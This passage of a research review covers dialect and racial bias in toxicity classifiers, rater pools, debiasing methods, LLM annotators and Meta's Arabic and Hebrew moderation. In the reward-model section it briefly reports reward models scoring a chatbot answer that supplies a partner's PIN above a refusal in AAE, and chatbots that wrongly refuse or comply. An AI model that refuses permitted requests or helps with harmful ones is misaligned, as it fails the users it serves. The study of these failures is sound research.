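| Training data and label | AAE tweets | White-aligned tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson: wrongly "offensive" | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Davidson: wrongly "hate speech" | 0.8% | 3.8% |
| Davidson: wrongly "neither" | 1.1% | 7.9% |
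| Founta: wrongly "abusive" | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Founta: wrongly "hateful" | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| Founta: wrongly "normal" | 4.2% | 30.5% |

The rows for "neither" and "normal" show the opposite error. The networks more often gave these labels to white-aligned tweets that raters had objected to, although in the Founta dataset some of those tweets were merely spam.

The 46.3% is the most striking number in the table but also one of the least reliable. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, split the data in the same way and found that raters had labelled 97% of the AAE tweets in the Davidson test set as toxic, leaving only 49 they considered harmless. With so few tweets, chance alone could move the rate by about 14 percentage points in either direction, and Xia and colleagues got 38.3% when they trained the same kind of network. The dataset also has three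 labels, so the "non-offensive" tweets presumably include some that raters called hate speech, and calling those offensive is hardly unfair. These problems probably don't explain the whole 37-point gap, but the Founta result is safer to quote because raters had labelled 71% of the AAE tweets there as toxic, which leaves many more harmless ones.

The 97% figure also explains why the Davidson network was more accurate on AAE tweets (94.3%) than on white-aligned ones (87.5%). When nearly every AAE tweet in a test set is labeled toxic, a network can achieve high accuracy on them by flagging almost all of them.

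### Telling raters about the dialect

These correlations could have arisen because raters misunderstood AAE, or because the search terms had collected unusually rude AAE tweets. To test the first explanation, Sap and colleagues had three groups of crowdworkers rate 1,351 tweets from the two datasets. The control group saw only the tweet, the second group also saw its estimated dialect, and the third was told the author's likely race. Each group gave every tweet five ratings. The table gives the share of ratings of AAE tweets that were a plain "yes", as opposed to "maybe" or "no".

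| | Control | Told the dialect | Told the likely race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could be offensive to anyone | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| Offensive to the rater | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

Both kinds of information significantly reduced the ratings of offence to anyone. Only information about race significantly reduced offence to the raters themselves.

This is good evidence that missing context raised the toxicity labels, because the tweets stayed the same. But the workers received more than a fact about the author. Their instructions also explained that certain words are "usually less toxic when used by a minority", and gave examples that are harmless in AAE. Some workers may have followed the hint without changing their minds, and Sap and colleagues acknowledge that others may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. About three quarters of the workers were white, so the study also can't say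 how AAE speakers would have rated the tweets. (Later experiments examine raters' own beliefs, and labels written by language models.)

Sap and colleagues did not train a new classifier on the ratings from the informed workers, so they did not measure how much of the gap in false positives those ratings would have removed.

### Five datasets and the same kind of classifier

Davidson and colleagues compared all five datasets, one of which Davidson had helped create. On each dataset they trained a simple classifier, a logistic regression based on counts of words and short phrases. They then ran all five classifiers on tweets from people who mostly wrote in the language the dialect model associates with Black or with white Americans. They repeatedly drew random samples from 1.1 million of these "black-aligned" tweets and 14.5 million "white-aligned" ones.

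Black-aligned tweets might get more flags simply because they contain more of the words that the classifiers had learned to flag. To test this, Davidson and colleagues repeated the comparison using only tweets that contained the n-word spelled with a final "-a", and again using only those that contained "bitch". In the table, a ratio of 2 means that a classifier gave the label to black-aligned tweets twice as often as to white-aligned tweets.

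| Training data and label | Black-aligned | White-aligned | Ratio, all tweets | Ratio, n-word tweets | Ratio, "bitch" tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem–Hovy: racism | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Waseem–Hovy: sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Waseem: sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Davidson: hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Davidson: offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
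| Golbeck: harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Founta: hateful | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| Founta: abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 | 1.3 | 1.0 |

Most of the ratios move towards 1 when the tweets share a keyword, though many stay above it. Some of this apparent fairness comes from indiscriminate flagging. The classifier trained on Founta labelled practically every tweet with the n-word as hateful or abusive, whoever wrote it. Davidson and colleagues had expected the classifiers to flag white-aligned tweets with the word more often, because the spelling they tested is one that African Americans typically use innocuously.

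The two words still explain only part of the overall gap. The classifier trained on the Davidson dataset flagged 22.2% of black-aligned tweets as hateful or offensive and 8.4% of white-aligned ones, a difference of 13.8 percentage points. The n-word appeared in 2.25% of black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of white-aligned ones, and "bitch" appeared in 1.7% and 0.5% respectively. Even if the classifier flagged every tweet with either word, they would account for about 3.3 of the 13.8 points. Other swear words could account for more of the gap.

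Because the type of classifier stayed the same, the differences between the rows must come from the datasets. But the datasets differ in their search terms, raters and labels, so we can't tell from this comparison which of these matters most. It does suggest that recruiting activists as raters isn't enough to remove the disparity, since the classifier trained on their labels still flagged black-aligned tweets as sexist twice as often.

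### Race, swearing and unreliable labels

Critics can fairly object that an estimated dialect is not an author's race. Many Black Americans don't write in AAE or use it only with certain people, and some people who write in it aren't Black. Sap and colleagues partly met this objection with 5.4 million tweets from survey participants who had reported their own race. The network trained on the Davidson dataset gave "offensive" an average probability of 20.0% on tweets by African American participants and 13.5% on tweets by white participants. For the one trained on Founta, the figures for "abusive" were 10.8% and 7.4%. Black authors were therefore affected, but less than the results for dialect would suggest. When the researchers compared tweets by estimated dialect instead, the Davidson network's averages were 38.7% and 18.5%. (Researchers have also had people check the dialect model's judgements,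 in work on how pretraining filters remove AAE from web text.)

Differences in topic and swearing are harder to rule out, because the dialect model works from words. If it treats a swear word as a sign of AAE and raters treat the same word as a sign of abuse, the two will correlate whatever the raters think of AAE grammar. To check for this, Sap and colleagues left out the tweets containing a given word, one word at a time. Nearly all the correlations held up, except the one with "hateful" in the Founta dataset, which fell from 0.14 to 0.05 when they left out tweets containing the n-word ending in "-a". For the other correlations, this rules out dependence on any single word but not on swearing in general.

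Topic may matter too. In *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling*, Davidson and Bhattacharya (2020) sorted the Founta tweets by topic and found that the vast majority of topics had no association with AAE, but a few were strongly associated with it and more often considered abusive. However, in *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, Resende (2024) tested six tools on tweets, YouTube text and transcripts of spoken interviews, and found that most of the tools still showed a bias against AAE expressions after controls for grammar, types of words and meaning.

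*Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) shows how much the choice of test items can affect measured differences between groups. The language model GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. When the comparison used the same sentences for every group, the excess for Black people shrank to 3.6 percentage points. Most of the remaining errors involved reclaimed slurs, which the test included only for some groups. These statements were about Black people rather than written in AAE, but a dialect test has the same weakness if its content differs between dialects.

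The labels used to count errors may also be wrong. Xia and colleagues argue that this makes the measured false positive rates for AAE too low. Suppose raters wrongly mark 40 of 100 harmless AAE tweets as toxic, and a classifier trained on such labels flags 36 of those 40 and 12 of the other 60. An evaluator who trusts the labels counts 12 errors among the 60 tweets labeled harmless, a rate of 20%, but the true rate is 48%. This argument holds if raters are mostly too harsh on AAE, as the experiment with informed raters suggests. If they also missed real abuse in AAE, some of the measured false positives would be correct.

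The tests on random tweets have a different problem. Nobody had labelled those tweets for toxicity, so the tests can show higher flag rates for AAE but not higher error rates. Sap and colleagues state that they assume the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in another. That is a reasonable starting point, but it would have been better to have a group of AAE speakers label a few thousand of the tweets.

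### Removing the bias after the fact

Relabelling 100,000 tweets is expensive, so several teams tried to correct the classifiers using the existing labels.

Mozafari, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2020), in *Hate Speech Detection and Racial Bias Mitigation in Social Media*, identified two-word phrases that appeared mostly under one label in the training data. They gave extra weight to tweets that used such a phrase under a different label, which made the phrase a weaker clue to the label. With the language model BERT trained on the Davidson dataset, the labelling rate for black-aligned tweets, as a multiple of the rate for white-aligned tweets, fell from 2.5 to 1.8 for "offensive" and from 2.2 to 1.4 for "hate". The classifier's F1 score, which combines precision with the share of harmful items caught, fell from 91 to 86.

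Their results suggest that the outcome depends on the type of model as well as the data. BERT trained on the two Waseem datasets combined labelled black-aligned tweets as racist 10.6 times as often as white-aligned ones, and 3.7 times as often after the reweighting. Davidson and colleagues' logistic regression, trained on the Waseem–Hovy tweets, had labelled black-aligned tweets as racist half as often as white-aligned ones. The datasets were not quite identical and the rates were low, but the difference between the two models is large.

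Xia and colleagues used adversarial training on a network with three parts. The first turned a tweet into numbers, the second used those numbers to predict toxicity, and the third used them to predict whether the tweet was in AAE. They trained the first part to produce numbers that would help the second but leave the third no better than chance. On the Founta data, this lowered the rate at which AAE tweets were wrongly labeled "offensive" from 20.9% to 17.7% and lowered accuracy by about one point. On the Davidson data, the rate rose from 38.3% to 42.6%, though the test set had few harmless AAE tweets. When they tried to remove more of the dialect information, the network became worse at detecting abuse because the clues to dialect and toxicity overlapped heavily.

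*Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared several debiasing methods on the Founta dataset. In "debiased training", a simple model first learns to predict toxicity from dialect alone, and the main model then learns to rely on other clues. In data filtering, the main model trains on only a third of the tweets, for example those that are hard to classify. The researchers also tried changing the labels, using GPT-3 to rewrite AAE tweets that raters had labelled toxic into white-aligned English. If a classifier classified the new version as harmless, they relabelled the original as harmless. This changed the labels of 954 of 8,260 tweets, or 12%.

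The last two columns of the table show how often each classifier flagged tweets by people who had reported their race.

| Method | False positive rate on AAE | Flagged, African American authors | Flagged, white authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.8% | 12.6% | 7.2% |
| Debiased training | 16.1% | 12.6% | 7.5% |
| Best data filtering | 13.7% | 11.7% | 6.4% |
| Relabelling | 12.7% | 10.6% | 6.9% |

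Debiased training barely helped. Filtering the training data reduced false positives on African American English, but African American authors went from 1.7 to 1.8 times as likely to be flagged as white authors. Relabelling the data instead lowered that ratio from 1.7 to 1.5.

Zhou and colleagues argue that these debiasing methods fall short because they were developed for tasks where the labels are mostly right and the model has only learned a shortcut. Changing how a model learns won't help if the training data labels a friendly AAE greeting as toxic.

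The relabelling experiment supports this explanation because it changed the labels and retrained the same kind of model, but it isn't conclusive. Every change relabelled an AAE tweet as harmless, so making 954 such changes at random might also have reduced the flags on AAE. A control that tested this would have been useful. The researchers checked 50 of the new labels by hand and agreed with 84% on average. GPT-3 also removed some swearing along with the dialect, turning "if you fuck with this" into "if you like this". The researchers present the method as a demonstration and warn against using it in practice.

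Iftimie and Zinn (2025) found that simple debiasing techniques could reduce the disparity, but that the techniques' success depended heavily on how the training data was put together. They originally wrote the report, *Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models*, in 2020.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

The penalty also appears in a widely used classifier that was not trained on the Twitter abuse datasets. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, tested toxic-bert, an open model trained on data from Jigsaw's first toxic comment competition. Its average toxicity score was 0.28 on 10,000 AAE tweets and 0.15 on 10,000 tweets in standard American English. The average "identity hate" scores were 0.046 and 0.005, respectively. The model flagged more of the AAE tweets at every threshold except the extremes.

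Ghimire estimated dialect with the same model as the earlier studies and assumed that all 20,000 tweets were harmless, so the objections about topic, swearing and missing labels apply here too. Ghimire suggests that AAE was rare in the training data and that the model came to associate unusual language with toxicity. This is possible, but the benchmark didn't examine the training data. Still, the result means that Hatebase searches and the Founta crowdworkers can't fully explain the penalty on AAE.

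Emotion classifiers and reward models have similar problems with AAE. In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025), the best emotion classifiers wrongly detected anger and disgust more often in AAE, and joy less often. One model's false positive rate rose from 25% on tweets with few AAE features to 60% on those with many. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during its training. These agreed with human preferences 4% less often on AAE text and frequently scored the version in white mainstream English higher.

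Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, controlled for topic by testing the same requests in several dialects. They took 4,616 prompts for image generators, about half of them harmful, and had GPT-5.4 rewrite each in AAE and four other varieties of English. The open filter NSFW-T wrongly flagged 15.6% of the harmless prompts in standard English, 32.4% in AAE and 43.8% in Chicano English. Its rate for Indian English was close to that for standard English, and its rate for Jamaican English was lower. OpenAI's moderation tool erred in the other direction, catching 30.0% of the harmful prompts in standard English but 26.9% in AAE.

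Kim and colleagues tested whether the filters were just reacting to unfamiliar spelling by adding typos to the standard prompts until a separate language model scored them as different from the originals as the dialect versions were. The typos did not reproduce the effect of dialect. The researchers then retrained the type of model behind NSFW-T on different mixtures of dialects, keeping the total amount of data fixed. The disparity grew with the share of standard English and disappeared when all six varieties had equal shares.

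This is the most direct evidence that a lack of dialect examples can cause such errors, though GPT-5.4 wrote the dialect prompts for both training and testing. One harmless prompt became "Black an' white photo, unmade bed all messed up", with light coming "through da window". A filter that classifies prompts in this style accurately might still misclassify what AAE speakers write.

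## Experiments that change who labels the data

Telling crowdworkers about a tweet's dialect changed their labels. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) instead varied who did the labeling. They had three groups of Americans label the same comments, then trained the same kind of model on each group's labels. Any difference between the models must come from the raters or from randomness in training.

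### Three pools of raters

Researchers from Google and Jigsaw took 25,500 of the forum comments that Borkan and colleagues had used. They selected the comments so that a third mentioned African Americans, a third mentioned LGBTQ people, and a third mentioned neither. The raters came from three pools, one of people who identify as African American, one of people who identify as LGBTQ, and a control pool of people who identify as neither. Five people from each pool rated every comment, which produced 382,500 ratings.

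The table shows how the odds of a harsher rating in the two specialised pools compared with those in the control pool.

| Question | African American pool | LGBTQ pool |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | +1% (not significant) | +4% |
| Attack on identity | +6% | +10% |
| Insult | −6% | +8% |
| Profanity | +5% | +4% |
| Threat | +40% | +22% |

Most of these differences are tiny. Even the 40% difference is small in absolute terms if threats are rare. For example, if the control pool saw a threat in 1% of comments, the African American pool would see one in about 1.4%. Recruitment may have made the pools more alike, because candidates first had to pass a test that rewarded agreement with Jigsaw's own answers.

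Disagreements in opposite directions also cancel out in the averages. On a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic", each specialised pool's average differed from the control pool's by at least one point on about 12% of comments. For instance, four of the five control raters considered "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family" toxic, but none of the LGBTQ raters did. All five LGBTQ raters objected to a comment that called homosexuality a deviation from normal human behaviour, while none of the control raters did.

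Goyal and colleagues picked these examples from the 100 largest disagreements, and with only five raters per pool, some large disagreements will occur by chance. Suppose exactly half the people in each of two pools consider a comment toxic and the other half consider it not toxic. The scores from five raters in each pool will still differ by at least one point about 11% of the time. Few comments divide people so evenly, so chance could explain a good part of the 12% but probably not all of it.

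### The models trained on their labels

Goyal and colleagues then trained a BERT model on each pool's labels and measured how well each model separated toxic from harmless text. The table gives the AUC on three test sets. HateCheck is a public collection of test cases for hate speech detectors.

| Test set | Control labels | LGBTQ labels | African American labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template sentences | 0.973 | 0.987 | 0.972 |
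| HateCheck | 0.746 | 0.792 | 0.709 |
| Forum comments | 0.903 | 0.869 | 0.914 |

The model trained on the LGBTQ pool's labels did best on the first two test sets and worst on the third, the forum comments. But ordinary crowdworkers had labelled those comments, so a model could score lower there either because it was wrong or because it agreed with LGBTQ raters where the crowdworkers did not. Goyal and colleagues similarly argue that whoever labels a benchmark decides which model counts as the best.

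Template sentences largely avoid this problem because their meaning is obvious. The researchers used them to calculate the BPSN AUC, which is low when harmless sentences about a group get higher toxicity scores than toxic sentences about others. The control model did poorly on "gay", "queer", "homosexual" and "muslim". The LGBTQ pool's labels improved the results for all four terms, though only slightly for "gay". The African American pool's labels improved the result for "muslim" but worsened those for "gay" and "queer".

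This result casts doubt on the idea that hiring raters from one marginalised group will make a classifier fairer to all of them. Shared identity can't explain the improvement on "muslim" either, since the researchers recruited neither pool for being Muslim. Some of the changes may be due to chance, because the researchers apparently trained each model only once, whereas Dixon and colleagues trained each of theirs ten times. The experiment also provides little evidence about AAE, because the researchers chose comments for the groups they mentioned, not for their dialect.

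### What raters believe

People who share an identity can still disagree about racism, so Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, measured raters' beliefs as well as their race. They asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts: five with an anti-Black message, five in AAE, and five with swear words. The participants also answered questionnaires about their attitudes, including a scale for racist beliefs that covered denial of racial inequality and resentment towards minorities.

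| Rater's belief | Correlation with calling anti-Black posts racist | Correlation with calling AAE posts racist |
|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.57 | 0.09 |
| Hate speech does harm | 0.53 | Not significant |
| Offensive speech should be free | −0.47 | Not significant |
| Conservative politics | −0.44 | 0.08 (borderline) |

Racist beliefs account for about a third of the variation (the squared correlation) in how racist people found the anti-Black posts, but less than 1% of the variation in how racist they found the AAE posts. No belief significantly predicted how *offensive* people found the AAE posts. In this study, raters' beliefs were therefore a serious source of under-protection but a very weak source of over-flagging.

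The correlation is strong partly because the questionnaire and the rating measure some of the same opinions. One of the anti-Black posts read, "Where is white history month?" Somebody who denies that racial inequality exists is unlikely to find that question racist. This overlap hardly matters to a developer, since the labels will differ either way.

In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, some of which also contained swearing or slurs. Conservative raters did find AAE posts more offensive and more racist than liberal raters did. The difference in racism ratings was largest for posts with the reclaimed spelling of the n-word.

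Black and white raters did not differ significantly on AAE posts in either study. With only about 80 Black participants, the first study could have missed a small difference, but probably not a large one. Sap and colleagues point out that Black Americans hold varied views of AAE. To find raters who understand the dialect, developers should probably test for that directly rather than rely on race.

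Even where race mattered, the two groups' ratings overlapped heavily. Black participants found the anti-Black posts more offensive than white participants did, with averages of 3.85 and 3.59 out of 5. If ratings in both groups follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Black participant would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen white participant about 58% of the time.

The researchers also found that Perspective's scores for anti-Black posts correlated more strongly with the racism ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs (0.29) than with those of people who scored low (0.17). Both correlations are weak, and the difference between them narrowly missed statistical significance, so this is only a hint that Perspective had learned to score these posts more as the first group does.

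### Raters of chatbots

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes a collection of 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into giving unsafe answers. A group of 123 Americans, balanced by ethnicity and gender, rated the safety of all 350. After the researchers removed 19 careless raters, each conversation had 104 ratings, whereas most datasets have three to five per item.

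In-house safety experts labelled the same conversations and disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of them. In 30% of all the conversations, the experts chose "unsafe" and the crowd chose "safe", and in 4% it was the other way round. A guard model trained on the crowd's majority would therefore learn to let through many replies that the experts would block.

A majority vote also overrides the views of small groups. Having more raters vote on each reply makes the majority label more stable, but it also makes the minority more likely to be outvoted. Suppose a fifth of the available raters belong to a group, all of them consider a reply harmful, and nobody else does. If three raters are chosen at random, the majority will label the reply harmful about 10% of the time. With five raters this falls to 6%, and with 104 it practically never happens.

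Keeping each group's ratings separate avoids this, but it assumes that a group has something like a common view. In the DICES data, which group agreed most depended on the measure. Latino raters agreed most by inter-rater reliability, while white raters agreed most by the share who chose the most popular answer. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate sincere disagreement from the effects of mistakes and badly designed questions.

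Newer studies have found differences between groups, but these are not always large or meaningful. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), women gave AI-generated images higher harm scores than men. Raters scored harm to themselves and harm to others separately, and the gap between the two scores was larger for white raters than for non-white raters. One explanation the study offers is that women and non-white raters are more sensitive to harm in the kinds of images that more often depict people like them.

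*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) compares the rules that seem to guide different groups' ratings of chatbot answers. Groups differed, for example, over whether a chatbot should refuse a high-stakes request, gently redirect the user or give practical advice. But for some groups, the rules that looked distinctive often led to the same label on the same example. A classifier trained only on the labels would learn nothing about the different reasons behind them.

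### Language models as raters

Many developers now have a language model write the labels because it is cheaper than hiring people. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested how dialect affects these labels by giving 19 models 20 short messages, each in both standard American English and AAE. Eighteen of the models labelled the AAE versions toxic more often, and the average gap across all 19 was 9 percentage points. Twenty messages are too few for a precise estimate, but differences in topic can't explain the gap because the two versions of each message had the same content.

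Dialect affected the labels much more than names. In a separate test, Törnberg inserted names typical of Black or white Americans into short biographies. Black names raised the share of "aggressive" labels by about one percentage point, and the models judged people with these names slightly more hireable. With texts in AAE, the share of "hireable" labels fell by 31 points. Törnberg suggests that developers may have corrected the bias that is easiest to check, so an audit that only swaps names could miss a model's bias against AAE.

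In *Large Language Model Annotation Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Okpala and Cheng (2025) had language models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3, label seven hate speech datasets, then trained classifiers on those labels. The classifiers put tweets in African American English (AAE) into categories such as "hate" and "abuse" more often than tweets in standard American English, and had a higher false positive rate on AAE. Classifiers trained on crowdworkers' labels had the same fault, so this result alone doesn't show that machine labels are worse than human ones.

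When Okpala and Cheng mentioned dialect in the prompt, even more AAE tweets ended up in the negative categories. The same remedy had made human raters more lenient in a 2019 experiment by Sap and colleagues, but those raters' instructions also explained that some words are less toxic when minorities use them. Without such an explanation, naming a dialect may mainly bring up stereotypes from a model's training text. *Who Speaks Matters* (2024) likewise found that four language models sometimes reversed their hate speech classifications when the prompt indicated the speaker's ethnicity, either explicitly or through dialect.

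A biased crowd worker affects only the comments they rate, and other raters can outvote them, but a language model may label the whole dataset with the same bias. Combining several models wouldn't help much if nearly all of them are biased in the same direction, as Törnberg's were.

Some researchers ask a language model to stand in for raters from different groups. *Do Large Language Models Reflect Demographic Pluralism in Safety?* (2026) has three models judge prompts under a stated demographic context. But models' ratings do not yet closely match those of the people they replace. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) compared a model's ratings of AI-generated images with those of people from many demographic groups. The rank correlation was 0.02 when the model received no demographic information and 0.23 when it did. Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2025), in *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*,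 found that the biases of models given such personas differed significantly from those of human raters.

### Reward models

Raters' judgements also shape chatbots through reward models, which learn to score answers by training on people's choices between two answers to the same prompt. If a reward model scores text in African American English inaccurately, the chatbot may learn to respond wrongly to people who write in it, including by refusing when it shouldn't or answering when it should refuse.

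Mire and colleagues tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, using both the original text and a version converted into African American English (AAE) by a set of rules. The models picked the better answer about 78% of the time in the original and 74% in AAE. All 17 did worse in AAE, by 1 to 7 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. For a prompt requesting the PIN of a partner's iPhone, the reward model scored a refusal higher in the original, but in the AAE version it scored an answer that supplied "1234" higher.

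The conversion rules may account for some of the drop in accuracy. AAE speakers who judged text converted with some of the rules found that it kept its meaning well, but they rated its naturalness only 3 out of 5. The researchers also compared the scores of 2,365 human-written AAE texts with those of standard English versions. When software wrote the AAE, all 17 models had scored the standard versions higher. With the human-written texts, only six scored the standard versions significantly higher, and nine scored the AAE significantly higher. This test has a weakness too, because the texts had no prompts, which reward models are normally given. The four-point drop in accuracy is better evidence of a problem than the models' generally higher scores for standard English.

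The experiment varied the text but not the raters, so it can't show whose preferences caused the drop. Developers seldom describe those raters in much detail. The models may have picked up a bias against AAE from the raters, or they may have been trained on too little AAE to evaluate it accurately.

### Whose labels count as correct

In *Improving hate speech detection with large language models*, Umansky, Kubli and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment much like that of Goyal and colleagues, but their aim was to find the best raters. Research assistants, activists, volunteers and two sets of crowdworkers labelled the same 494 German comments from Swiss newspapers. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on each group's labels. This improved the model only when the group had recognised hate speech better than the original model did, and the research assistants' labels helped the most. The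 activists were usually right when they called a comment harmful, but they missed more harmful comments than any other group.

"Better" and "right" here mean agreement with reference labels written by three of the paper's authors, who initially agreed on close to 80% of the comments and settled the rest by discussion. This procedure is sensible, and one of the three had long experience with marginalised groups. But if the activists had written the reference labels, the research assistants' labels might have been the ones counted as mistakes.

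A rater's group is also a poor guide to how much to trust them. *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* (2024) combined five datasets with 219,359 ratings of offensive language and found that demographics explained only a fraction of the mismatch between language models and human raters. The other factors it examined included how difficult each item was to label.

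Sap and colleagues recommend that dataset creators report their raters' attitudes and that developers model the spread of opinions instead of a single label. A platform could then see, for example, that most LGBTQ raters consider a comment hateful and most other raters do not. It would still have to decide which group to follow when choosing whether to remove the comment, and collecting more ratings would not settle that.

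## Meta's Arabic and Hebrew classifiers

Large platforms can train classifiers on their moderators' decisions about which posts break the rules, which is cheaper than recruiting raters to label posts. If the moderators misunderstand a dialect, the classifier may reproduce their errors. This probably happened with Palestinian Arabic on Facebook and Instagram, but Meta, which owns both, has not published the error rates that would show whether it did.

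In May 2021, protests over the eviction of Palestinian families in East Jerusalem grew into a conflict in which Hamas fired rockets at Israel and Israel carried out airstrikes on Gaza. Civil society groups wrote to Meta to complain about restrictions on Palestinian speech, and about antisemitism and incitement on its platforms. Meta commissioned a review from the consultancy BSR (Business for Social Responsibility), which published its findings as *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta's Impacts in Israel and Palestine in May 2021* (2022).

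### A classifier for one language

In May 2021 Meta had a "hostile speech" classifier for Arabic but none for Hebrew. Such a classifier detects hate speech and calls for violence before users report them. BSR found that Meta proactively detected potentially violating content at a significantly higher rate in Arabic than in Hebrew. BSR attributed much of the difference to the missing Hebrew classifier and to Meta's rules on terrorist organisations.

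BSR also found that Meta wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user, while harmful Hebrew content seems to have stayed up more often. BSR relied on interviews and internal documents for the second finding, because Meta had no measure of the harmful posts it missed. BSR blames the missed Hebrew posts on the lack of a classifier and the loss of Hebrew-speaking staff and contractors in the preceding weeks. But Meta also sometimes left up incitement against Israelis and praise of Hamas, and it wrongly removed some posts by Israelis.

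Meta had no Hebrew classifier to produce false positives, so Hebrew speakers faced fewer automated removals, but the people attacked in Hebrew posts had less protection. Hebrew was in much the same position as Hindi written in Latin letters in the test by Sabadin and colleagues, where a keyword list flagged nothing.

A wrongful removal could add a "strike" to the user's account, and strikes could make the account harder to find or push its posts lower in other people's feeds. Meta withdrew a strike if the user appealed successfully, but people who never appealed kept theirs. Meta did not notify users when it reduced the visibility of their posts.

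### From a reviewer's mistake to a classifier's

Spoken Arabic varies greatly between countries, and BSR suspects that Meta did not reliably send Palestinian posts to reviewers who understood the dialect. Reviewers who did not understand it would have misjudged some posts. Meta trained its Arabic classifiers on reviewers' assessments, so the classifiers probably learned the same mistakes. BSR also expected lower accuracy because Palestinian Arabic is less common than other dialects. Hebrew reviewers had an easier task because Hebrew is more standardised and most of its speakers live in Israel, so the reviewers usually knew both the language and the context.

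Training a classifier can remove reviewers' occasional mistakes but make their common ones more consistent. Suppose 100 harmless posts contain the same Palestinian expression, and reviewers mistake it for a threat in 60 of them. A classifier that learns to give the expression a score of 0.6 will flag all 100 posts at a threshold of 0.5. If Meta then checks those flags against the reviewers' decisions, 60% will appear correct, although all of them are wrong. If the reviewers had misread only 40 of the posts, the classifier would have flagged none.

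There is good evidence that many reviewers did not know the dialects they had to review. MPR News' *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (2021), an Associated Press story based on internal documents disclosed by former product manager Frances Haugen, reports that most of the moderators handling Arabic were Moroccan and that some relied at times on Google Translate. TechCentral quotes a document acknowledging that few or no reviewers spoke Yemeni, Libyan or Gulf Arabic. The problem extends beyond Meta. Moderators who work for social media companies' contractors, interviewed for the Internet Society Foundation's *Content Moderation in the Global South* (2025), blamed most errors on a poor understanding of the language, since an Egyptian might have to judge Tunisian posts.

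In *Towards Responsible Natural Language Annotation for the Varieties of Arabic*, Meta researchers Bergman and Diab (2022) drew on a study of how people labelled Arabic social media posts and argued that dataset creators should involve people with linguistic and cultural expertise.

The evidence that the classifiers learned these mistakes is weaker. BSR lists higher error rates for Palestinian Arabic as a possible cause for Meta to investigate, and elsewhere calls the classifiers "likely less accurate" for that dialect. It reports no experiment to test whether the classifiers learned the mistakes, such as having Palestinian Arabic speakers relabel some of the training posts, retraining the classifier and comparing the errors.

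### Rules, lists and a blocked hashtag

Meta's moderation also treated Arabic speakers differently for reasons that better training labels would not have fixed. The table lists these reasons, which come from BSR's review. The last two may have reduced how many people saw a post even when Meta did not remove it.

| Factor | What happened |
|---|---|
| Lists of banned organisations | Meta's rules draw on US terrorist designations, which focus disproportionately on people and groups that identify as Muslim. Hamas governed Gaza, but the rules made no exception for praising its work in government. |
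| Keyword blocklist | A worker in Meta's outsourced services copied terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade. Meta then hid #AlAqsa, which many people used for posts about the mosque, from search results. |
| Staffing | The number of cases rose up to tenfold on peak days, and Meta had too few Arabic and Hebrew reviewers. |
| Limits on resharing | Meta deliberately reduced the visibility of all repeatedly reshared content in Israel and Palestine. |
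| Software faults | Two Instagram faults affected the reach of stories worldwide on 5 and 6 May. |

Sometimes the errors came from Meta's rules. The Oversight Board, a body that Meta created to review its moderation, examined Meta's treatment of "shaheed", an Arabic word often translated as "martyr". Meta presumed that anyone who used the word for a person on its banned list was praising that person. Meta acknowledged that it might be removing a significant amount of speech that was not meant as praise. Even a reviewer fluent in Palestinian Arabic would have had to apply this rule, and a classifier trained on that reviewer's decisions would have learned the same rule.

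Governments also influenced which posts Meta examined. Ashraf Zeitoon, who headed Facebook's policy work in the Middle East and North Africa until 2017, told the Associated Press that Israeli agencies flooded the company with takedown orders.

BSR did not estimate how many wrongful removals came from each of these causes, so the classifier's share is unknown.

### Unpublished rates and the question of intent

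Meta gave BSR internal data on Arabic and Hebrew cases from Israel and Palestine, including decisions by reviewers and automated systems. BSR published almost no figures from it, saying the data did not meet the quality requirements for detailed disclosure. The public therefore can't see the proactive detection rates, the number of wrongful removals per user, or the Arabic classifier's error rates in any dialect.

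Meta estimated what share of posts broke its rules for whole markets such as Arabic, but had no data for Israel and Palestine specifically. BSR could therefore adjust for the number of Arabic and Hebrew speakers, but not for differences in how often each group's posts broke the rules.

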